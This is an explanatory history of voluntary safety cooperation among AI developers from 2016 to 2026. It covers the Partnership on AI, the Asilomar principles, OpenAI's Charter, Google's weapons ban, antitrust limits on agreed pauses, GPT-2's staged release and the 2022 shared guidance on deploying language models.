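# The record of cooperation among AI developers, 2016 to 2026

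## What counts as cooperation, and how to tell whether it changed anything

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies build them. The best known are the American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok). Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also build models, and Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI are some months behind. These companies compete for customers and researchers. Since 2016, many of them have also made promises about safety to each other or to governments, and have occasionally worked on safety together.

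Rivals might want to cooperate because being careful takes time and money. Before a release, a company can spend weeks on red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it do harm. It can also spend heavily on guarding the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because whoever holds them can run the model. A firm that does this while its competitors don't may fall behind. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) describes this as a collective action problem, in which every firm would be better off if all took care, but each has a reason not to.

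Some invented numbers show how the trap works. Two firms have equally good models, and each must choose between testing for three more months and releasing now. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3. If both rush, each gets 2, since an accident at either firm would hurt the whole industry. If only one rushes, it takes the customers and gets 4, while the careful firm gets 1. Whatever the other firm does, a firm gets one point more by rushing. So both rush and get 2, when they could each have had 3 if both had tested.

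The result depends on the numbers. If customers insist on safe products, or regulators punish unsafe ones, the careful firm does better than 1 and may not need its rival's cooperation. Askell and colleagues claimed only that existing incentives may be too weak and that competition could weaken them further. Developers don't have to be greedy to race, either. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each developer may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that the responsible thing is to stay ahead.

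### Five kinds of effort

Cooperation here covers anything that rival developers do jointly for safety, and any promise that several of them make in the same or similar terms. It also takes in a single company's public promise about how it will treat its rivals. A firm that tightens its own rules for its own reasons is not cooperating, though its rules may later become part of a shared pledge. The efforts fall into five kinds:

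- Statements of principle set out aims or values. OpenAI's charter, for instance, includes a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that gets close to human-level AI first.
- In a pledge to a government, companies promise officials that they will do certain things, as seven of them did at the White House in July 2023.
- Membership bodies are standing organisations with staff and a programme of work, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded that same month.
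- Exchange of information means passing on flaws, threats or test results. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes three rivals pooling signs that outsiders were training models on their outputs.
- Common standards are shared rules or methods for testing and releasing models, the intended work of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned in 2026.

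One arrangement can belong to several kinds at once. The exchange that Bloomberg describes, for example, ran through the Frontier Model Forum. Other writers sort cooperation by activity instead of form. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, reports of incidents and near-misses, pooled computing power, jointly built models for safety tests, and agreed pauses, among others. That list is better for asking what would reduce risk, but sorting by form is better for following a record because the form largely determines what an outsider can see. Anyone can read a pledge, but exchanges of information mostly happen in private, and Felstead found very few public details of how the Forum's members share what they know.

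Most of these efforts rest on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, wondered how much force such promises would have without legislation. Wang, Huang and colleagues were blunter in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, writing that companies face no penalties for breaking the commitments, that often nobody monitors compliance, and that signing could be mistaken for action.

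Shared rules are also difficult because companies release their models in different ways. A company that keeps its weights private and serves the model over the internet can watch for misuse and block it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and those safeguards are gone once the weights are on someone else's computer. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that cheap further training can remove the refusals the developer built in. A rule requiring companies to monitor their users therefore means little for an open-weight model, and a rule against releasing weights would fall almost entirely on the firms that release them.

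### What antitrust law lets competitors agree on

Antitrust law limits how companies can cooperate. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A few types, including agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without hearing the justification.

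Suppose a researcher at one company finds a string of text that makes the company's model ignore its safeguards. She suspects that it also works on a rival's model and tells the rival, and both companies fix the flaw. Customers lose nothing, and a court applying the rule of reason would have an obvious benefit to weigh. Now suppose the same two companies agree not to release their next models before March, to give both time to look for such flaws. The motive is the same, but the competitors are agreeing to keep products off the market, which looks very much like a restriction of output.

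Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction, but no company's lawyer can count on that.

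How the companies arrange a delay matters a great deal. Felstead works through four designs that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed for pausing work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

| Design | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable: possibly illegal per se |
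| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses at all of them | Easier to defend, though one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product |
| A law requires the pause | None |

A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it in detail, notify each other, check compliance and punish defectors. But Felstead notes that those same features would prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague promise is legally safer but much harder to hold anyone to. This may explain some of the vagueness in the record, although companies have other reasons to be vague.

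Sharing a flaw carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on a delay, but its legality is not certain, and a message that also mentioned prices or launch plans would be riskier. For ordinary computer security, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, declared in 2014 that the law should not prevent the sharing of information about cyber threats. Congress wrote that protection into statute the next year. Just Security argues that the statute does not cover the newer risks of AI models, and that company lawyers are still unwilling to let researchers call their counterparts at other companies. The two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), they began asking for comments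 on a replacement only in February 2026.

Favorable guidance also would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can bring their own cases, and a successful private plaintiff can collect three times the damages. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own. The suit has not yet established anything about the law, but it shows that the lawyers' worry had some basis.

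A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would create an antitrust exception for information sharing and coordinated delays that address listed security risks. Companies would have to prove good faith and notify the Justice Department before any delay. Just Security's article supports the bill, and its writers had helped develop the idea. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, called for deep suspicion of firms that want both new regulation and an exemption. He worried that the combination would shield today's leaders from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One cited a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that suppress competition.

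Antitrust law is both a real obstacle and a convenient excuse. It explains the absence of an agreed pause much better than it explains a company's failure to publish its own test results, since a company can publish those without anyone else's consent. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep the companies apart.

### Four tests

Announcements are poor evidence of what an effort achieved. Four questions do better.

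*Was a specific act promised?* If a company promises to "publish the results of outside testing within thirty days of each release," anyone can check on the thirty-first day whether it did, whereas a promise to "take security seriously" rules nothing out. Wang and colleagues ask that a commitment state both its goal and the evidence that would show completion. Many promises are only partly specific. The companies at the White House said they would release model weights only when they intended to, and Ee and O'Brien observed that the text did not indicate how they should decide.

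A company's own word is the weakest evidence that it kept a promise. Outside researchers who read everything the company publishes can provide better evidence, but they see only what it chooses to release, and a company may protect its model weights well without disclosing how. An auditor or government office with access to the models can verify more. Missing evidence does not prove that a company broke its promise, but the company's claim is less credible if it could easily supply the evidence and doesn't.

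*Would the firm have done it anyway?* A hypothetical company, Larkspur, sells a model to hospitals. Hospitals won't buy an untested product, so since 2021 Larkspur has paid outside experts to red-team every release. In 2023 it signs a pledge to do this. A year later an auditor finds that all four of that year's releases were properly tested. Larkspur has kept its word, but it would have run the same four tests without the pledge.

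An initiative changed a company's conduct if the company would probably have acted differently without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the initiative, so the evidence has to be indirect. Timing is one kind of evidence. A firm that had no outside testers and hired them two months after signing a pledge is a more likely example of changed conduct than Larkspur. Comparing signatories with other firms also helps. If the share of releases with outside testing rises from 50 to 80 per cent among signatories, and from 20 to 50 per cent among the rest, the signatories still look more careful. But both groups rose by 30 percentage points, so some other cause, perhaps customers or the threat of a law, probably moved the whole industry. Even this comparison is rough for frontier AI, because there are few companies to compare, the careful ones may be the most likely to sign, and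 a pledge can also influence firms that never signed it.

*Did it continue once it required sacrifice?* Developers can easily promise to do what requires little sacrifice, so it is more informative to see whether they keep their promises when a rival pulls ahead or a large contract is at stake. In February 2026, Anthropic, long regarded as the most safety-minded of the big developers, narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) places the change in the context of growing competition.

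### The verdicts

The answers lead to one of five verdicts on a promise.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kept | The companies did what they promised, evidence beyond their own assurance supports this, and they have not stopped |
| Partly kept | Some signatories did it and others did not, or they did only part of it, or the evidence covers only part |
| Turned into law | A binding rule now requires the substance of the promise |
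| Lapsed | The companies withdrew or weakened the promise, or left it unfulfilled after it fell due |
| Never tested | The occasion for the promised act has not arisen, or the wording is so loose that no conduct could break it |

"Never tested" matters most for conditional promises. A company may promise not to release a model if it cannot reduce the model's severe risks enough. If it has never judged one of its models to be that dangerous, its clean record is weak evidence of what it would do with one.

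Whether a promise changed conduct is a separate finding from whether it was kept. Larkspur's pledge counts as "kept" but changed nothing, while a promise that lapsed in its fourth year may have altered what a company did in the first three. A pledge classed as "turned into law" may not have influenced the law either. Legislators may copy a pledge because companies showed that it was workable, or they may have already been planning the same rule, and similar wording doesn't show which.

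## 2016 to 2020: the Partnership on AI, the Asilomar principles and the first company charters

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, the industry's first joint body. In January 2017, researchers and executives at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for the field. OpenAI and Google each published rules for themselves in 2018. Most of these texts are still online, but few of the promises in them were specific enough to be clearly violated.

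### A forum without rules for its members

The founders gave the new non-profit the tasks of improving public understanding of AI and developing best practices for it. Its members would do joint research on subjects such as fairness, privacy and the reliability of AI systems, and publish it under an open licence. The founders also said the organisation did not intend to lobby governments, according to the announcement in AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*. They did not commit to changing any product, or to following the best practices once they had agreed on them. Members would only "endeavor to uphold" tenets such as being accountable to a broad range of stakeholders.

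The founders of the Partnership on AI had different hopes for it. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, said he wanted to "improve customer trust and benefit society" (Fortune, 2016). Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's London laboratory DeepMind, was more ambitious. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, he wrote of breaking down barriers between the companies' AI teams and of new models of accountability (Suleyman, 2016). Every developer wants customer trust, so working for it together requires no sacrifice. Accountability would have required a way for rivals or outsiders to object to what a company was doing, and the founders announced none.

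Companies and outsiders hold equal numbers of seats on the board. Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were the first co-chairs (Conn, 2016). Apple, the only big technology company missing at the start, joined in January 2017, according to Vanian's (2017) *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*. This brought the number of company seats to six, and the Partnership filled six independent seats at the same time. Most of the independent trustees came from universities, think tanks and charities, but MSPoweruser's *Apple has joined the Partnership on AI as a founding member* also lists Dario Amodei among them. He was then at OpenAI and is now chief executive of Anthropic. He could presumably fill an independent seat because OpenAI was a non-profit at the time.

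Apple and the five original companies funded the Partnership on AI's early years with multi-year grants. They also held their board seats as institutions. *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* confirmed that all six still had seats when Apple and Facebook changed their representatives.

The Partnership on AI's membership grew quickly, reaching 100 in September 2019 when eleven organisations joined, among them Chatham House and the Canadian public broadcaster (Partnership on AI, *New Partners To Bolster Perspective For Responsible AI*, 2019). At the end of 2020 it had 98 partners: 52 non-profits, 26 academic institutions, 17 companies and three media organisations. This growth made the Partnership a better place for companies to hear from critics, but it did little for cooperation between rivals, since hardly any of the newcomers built advanced AI.

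### Baidu and Access Now leave

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI in October 2018 (CNN, *Silicon Valley is working with China to ease fears about AI*, 2018). Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, said that any conversation about the future of AI without China was incomplete, and the Partnership expected to add more Chinese members. No other Chinese company had joined by the time Baidu left in June 2020.

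Lyons told Wired that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. Baidu said it was still discussing renewing its membership. Knight (2020), in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, placed the exit in the context of worsening relations between the two countries. The US government had tightened trade restrictions on several Chinese AI companies, though not on Baidu. Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said that China and AI had become "a hot potato". IndiaAI also reported that experts linked the exit to these tensions.

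The fee was tiny for Baidu. The Partnership had projected revenue of $8.1 million and had 23 for-profit members, so their dues averaged at most about $350,000. Baidu's 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion, about 44,000 times that amount. A temporary shortage of money is a poor explanation for a long absence, and Baidu is not among the partners listed in Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. Still, companies do cut small expenses in a bad year, and nobody has produced evidence of Baidu's reasons. The Partnership, the industry's oldest joint body, has no large Chinese developer among its members.

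Access Now, an international digital-rights group, joined the Partnership hoping to influence companies and resigned in October 2020 after about a year. It wrote in its resignation letter that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technology for mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

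Lyons replied through VentureBeat that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years and that changing industry practice takes time. She saw the first signs of change in "incremental choices" by member companies, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to build software that detects deepfakes (convincing AI-made fake videos). She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them.

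Neither side offered much evidence. Access Now was reporting one member's impression, and its letter gave no cases. But the Partnership was in a far better position to provide some, and joining a contest was a small achievement for four years. In June of that year, two members, Amazon and Microsoft, did suspend sales of facial recognition to American police. They did so during the largest protests in US history, while the Partnership took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

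The Partnership took a firm position in April 2020, when it argued publicly that the US Justice Department should not use an algorithm called PATTERN to help decide which prisoners to send home during the pandemic, because racial bias in the data would probably widen disparities. PATTERN was a government tool, while facial recognition was a product that members sold. Lyons explained the difference in treatment by saying that the Partnership chose its subjects case by case, according to where it could have the most effect. The companies held half the board seats, which may also explain the difference, though there is no evidence that they blocked anything.

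### What the Partnership does now

The Partnership on AI has more than 150 partners and works mainly as a research and policy organisation. It has issued guidance on publishing research and releasing models. In 2025 it published reports on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and set up a European steering committee. In October 2026 it opened a programme on AI and psychological well-being. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are still partners, but the 2025 list does not include Anthropic or Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI.

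In *Progress Through Partnership*, a history of its first ten years, the Partnership on AI claims several effects on its members. The most convincing claim concerns data enrichment, the paid human work of labelling and cleaning training data. In 2021 the Partnership published recommendations on how companies should source this work, and DeepMind adopted them the next year. The timing supports the claim, as does the fairly specific change DeepMind made. But the Partnership is reporting on its own influence, and how companies treat these workers has little to do with whether rivals cut corners on testing.

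The Partnership's founders also intended it to stay out of lobbying, but it says it entered "the policy sphere" in 2023, and in 2025 it contributed to drafting the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Advising officials is not necessarily lobbying, but it is far from the founders' plan to publish research and leave governments alone.

Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, said in July 2026 that "the responsible AI field does not lack principles", but she thought it lacked proof. Partnership on AI (2026) then announced a database, due to open to the public in spring 2027, where organisations will record what they are doing about responsible AI, and an annual report to assess the entries. Because the organisations will be describing themselves, much of the database's value will depend on how thoroughly the assessors check the entries.

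The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed more than 150 papers, websites and reports to see what 13 model developers disclose about the effects of their models. It found moderate progress among the leading companies in reporting incidents and violations of usage rules, and limited progress among the rest. The public still can't tell how common serious incidents are. This review is closer to the accountability Suleyman wrote about in 2016 than anything the Partnership had in its early years, although it covers only what the companies choose to publish.

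### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, organised the Asilomar conference to find out whether AI researchers had a common view of the technology's future. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were written. The organisers drafted a list from opinions in existing reports, then surveyed attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups worked on the wording and sometimes produced several competing versions of one principle. The organisers then polled everyone on each version, and each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

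The principles cover research funding, privacy, autonomous weapons and much else. The fifth, headed "Race Avoidance", is the one that concerns cooperation between developers:

> "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

Anyone may sign the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), and the counter on its web page shows 5,720 signatures. An apparently older tally on the same page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. Early signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk. They signed as individuals, so no company took on even a nominal obligation.

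A 90 per cent threshold favours wording that people can interpret differently. One principle, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, drew different readings from two signatories. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but complained that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was coming soon, which he considered a distraction from problems like job loss. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it to mean that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as it possibly can. The race-avoidance principle is just as open to interpretation. It does not specify which standards count or what form the cooperation should take, and it offers no guidance to a team whose rivals refuse to cooperate.

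Conn (2017) acknowledged in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, an FLI article about this principle, that the first team to a breakthrough could expect money, prestige and market power. The principle did not change those rewards.

It is hard to show that any signatory acted on the principle. The best candidate is OpenAI's Charter, which addressed the same danger 15 months later. But the Charter does not mention Asilomar, and OpenAI described it as a strategy it had refined over the previous two years, so the work had begun before the conference. Sutskever and his colleagues probably signed the principle because they already agreed with it.

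Later events also suggest that signatories carried on as before. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures, but no major developer paused. Elon Musk, who had signed both the Asilomar principles and the letter, launched xAI that same year. None of this violated the Asilomar principle on avoiding corner-cutting, since a developer can race and still maintain that it isn't cutting corners.

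Others continued to cite the principles in later years. A 2023 California resolution, reproduced on LegiScan, recites them. The principles have also drawn criticism over who wrote them. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) class them among the industry's own principles and use the history of biotechnology to show their limits.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), when it was a non-profit laboratory with no significant commercial product. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and it defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Charter has four parts, on sharing the benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions.

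OpenAI made an unusual promise in the safety section of its charter. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions, so it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

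The clause directly addresses the incentive to rush. Suppose a careful developer is a year from AGI and OpenAI is three months behind it. The leader wants six more months for testing but would lose its lead by taking them. If OpenAI stops competing and sends its researchers to help, the leader can take the six months. No other promise from this period would have required a developer to give up so much.

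However, OpenAI alone would judge whether the trigger had been met, meaning that a rival was ahead, would probably succeed within two years, and had good enough values and precautions. A company that considers itself the most careful developer will rarely find a rival that qualifies. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, because OpenAI believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A "case-by-case agreement" with a competitor to stop competing would also be an obvious target for an antitrust suit.

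OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause or that any rival had met the conditions. The full text was still on its website in August 2026, but the clause's status is doubtful. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles*, and stopping to help a rival was not among them. The closest statement is that OpenAI expects it will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) described the five as the principles that guide its work.

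Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. That may well be right, but Altman's post neither repealed nor mentioned the Charter. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain what has become of the Charter's clause on stepping aside. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that Altman presented only two possible futures, one in which a few companies hold the power and one in which the public does. He left out a future with competing developers, which is the situation the clause was written for.

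One part of the Charter now has legal force. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before they let it restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over the restructuring, considers the most important concession to be the requirement that directors weigh only the mission when they decide on safety and security. But a duty to benefit all of humanity is much harder to enforce than a promise to stop competing. OpenAI's latest idea about racing, from *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), is shared limits for developers in general, whereas the promise to stop competing had bound only OpenAI.

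### Google's weapons ban and the retreat from limits on military use

Google's AI Principles came out of a dispute with its staff. In 2017 the company began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. At the start of June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a few days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles.

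Google's principles set out seven objectives for its AI, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. They also listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

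The ban probably changed what Google did. In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. Few voluntary commitments in AI have given a company a reason to give up a chance at that much money, though Google also lacked some of the necessary security certifications and might not have won anyway. The Maven decision is weak evidence, since it came before the principles and the protests are enough to explain it.

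In February 2025 Google deleted the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, defended the change by citing global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. The revised principles refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, but do not rule out weapons.

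Other developers had already loosened their rules. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons. Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use until November 2024, when it made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Anthropic made exceptions that year for some government intelligence work. The companies were responding to the same customers and the same rivalry with China, and each change made it easier for the next company to loosen its own rules. Nothing suggests that they agreed on these changes with each other.

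In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US administration unfettered access to its models for military purposes. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, as Desmarais recounts, although it said that its contract also had limits. Some users boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Claude, and by April Anthropic's valuation was about the same as OpenAI's, so the refusal did not ruin the company. But it did not stop the military from getting AI, because a competitor was willing to supply it. If the large developers had kept a common ban, the government would have had fewer suppliers to choose from, but an agreement among them to refuse a customer would have raised antitrust problems.

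### Which promises could be broken

Google dropped its ban on military use after almost seven years, and OpenAI also dropped its broader ban. Those bans were specific enough to check, but most of the other promises were never tested.

| Promise | Could an outsider tell if it failed? | Verdict | Changed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI: publish research and best practices, with an evenly split board | Yes | Kept | A little, on the sourcing of data work |
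| Asilomar: cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety | No | Never tested | None shown |
| OpenAI Charter: stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI | Only if OpenAI admitted that the conditions applied | Never tested, and absent from the 2026 principles | None shown |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Mostly | Lapsed in February 2025 | Probably, in 2018 |
| OpenAI: no military use of its models | Mostly | Lapsed in January 2024 | Unknown |

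The Partnership's promises were easy to keep because they required members to do little more than talk, publish and pay dues. Only individual companies made promises that required them to give up something significant. A text that 90 per cent of a conference must support, or that has to suit both Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union, is usually vague. Google's managers could write a definite ban because they didn't need another company's consent, but they could also delete it without consulting anyone.

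## 2019 to 2023: shared guidance on releasing language models

In early 2019, AI researchers usually published their trained models with their papers. On 14 February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of fairly coherent text, but did not release the full version. Other developers with similar models had to decide whether to do the same. Over the next five years they and the Partnership on AI wrote several sets of shared, nonbinding advice on how to release language models.

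### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The company therefore released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model and withheld the training data. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It knew some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and mainly hoped to gain time for a discussion.

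Academics mostly disliked the decision. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. People working on AI policy were more appreciative, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

In May OpenAI turned the decision into a procedure it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, study the effects of each, and meanwhile share the full model privately with research partners. OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

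The partners' results did affect the last step. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but by November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". That doesn't show that the delay prevented harm, since GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. Others had released larger models since August, but OpenAI still finished its schedule to give later developers a complete example.

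There is better evidence that staged release changed what other developers did. Hugging Face, which hosts and builds models, decided not to release its large version of GPT-2, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their own model, Grover. OpenAI recorded in August that AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and remarked that this size matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. According to CSET, an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

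These developers had signed no agreement, and they probably would have released more without OpenAI's example. But the restraint lasted only months, and not everyone held back. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, made an open-source copy of GPT-2. He argued that withholding the model did more to slow research on detecting fake text than to prevent copying. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

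OpenAI also learned that developers were poorly prepared to coordinate. It spoke to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and found the conversations difficult because they involved unreleased, proprietary systems. It often did not know whom to contact at other organisations.

### The Partnership's advice on publishing research

In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited AI researchers to a dinner where they played the review panel of an imaginary company. The panel had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough that criminals might exploit, such as a much better generator of fake video. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the 20 researchers they surveyed split three ways. Some thought openness was almost always best, some wanted a review before publication, and some preferred sharing within trusted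 groups. But they agreed that if the field was going to restrict publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

Developers need common rules because each has an incentive to rush, which also makes safety testing a collective problem. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* describes an organisation that delays a release to work on safeguards, while a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without them. The Partnership also worried that a company could restrict access to its research to protect its intellectual property and claim to be acting responsibly.

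Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations, which did little about either problem. Researchers should include the likely consequences of their work in their papers and discuss such consequences routinely. Research managers should review risks earlier and commend staff who point them out. Conferences and journals should judge how well authors had considered the consequences, and set up a separate process for deciding what to do about risky papers. Separating the two was sensible, because authors will leave out the risks if they expect a frank account of them to get their paper rejected.

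NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had already begun requiring statements of broader impact in 2020, so the Partnership was partly endorsing an existing practice. The Partnership's advice also addressed research papers, just as companies were moving from publishing models to selling access to them. It acknowledged that the industry had no established standards for deploying AI products and called for more work on them.

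### The joint recommendation of June 2022

OpenAI began offering access to its next model, GPT-3, in June 2020. Customers used it through an API, a connection that let them send text to a model running on OpenAI's computers. AI21 Labs and Cohere, a Canadian start-up, sold their models the same way, and on 2 June 2022 the three competitors published a joint recommendation for any organisation that develops or deploys a large language model. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) sets out three principles:

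| Principle | Main practices recommended |
|---|---|
| Prohibit misuse | Publish rules against harmful uses such as spam and fraud. Ban high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. Enforce the rules, for example with rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch |
| Mitigate unintentional harm | Evaluate models comprehensively, reduce bias in training data and use human feedback to make models safer. Document known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code |
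| Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders | Build diverse teams, publish lessons about safety and misuse, and ensure good conditions for the workers who label data or review outputs, who should be able to opt out of a task |

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft praised the effort in statements of support, but none said it would adopt the practices. John Bansemer of CSET and Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's centre for research on such models, also gave statements of support. Liang wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to help write the detailed norms, and said the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

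The supporters did not include Meta, Amazon, Hugging Face or any Chinese developer. Nobody has reported whether the authors asked them. Meta and Hugging Face had a practical reason to be less interested, since both favoured releasing model weights. The authors hoped their advice would be useful for open models too, but they had based it on selling access through an API, where a developer can enforce measures such as rate limits.

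The recommendation also did not specify which evaluations would count as comprehensive or require anyone to publish the results. VentureBeat called the advice rather abstract and pointed out that nobody could enforce it, even against the companies that wrote it. VentureBeat suspected that the companies were preparing for the European Union's AI Act.

OpenAI had adopted much of this before June. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published that March, described reviewing customers' intended uses, limiting how much they could generate, testing models before release and building software to detect banned content. OpenAI also said it was discussing these issues with other companies that deployed language models.

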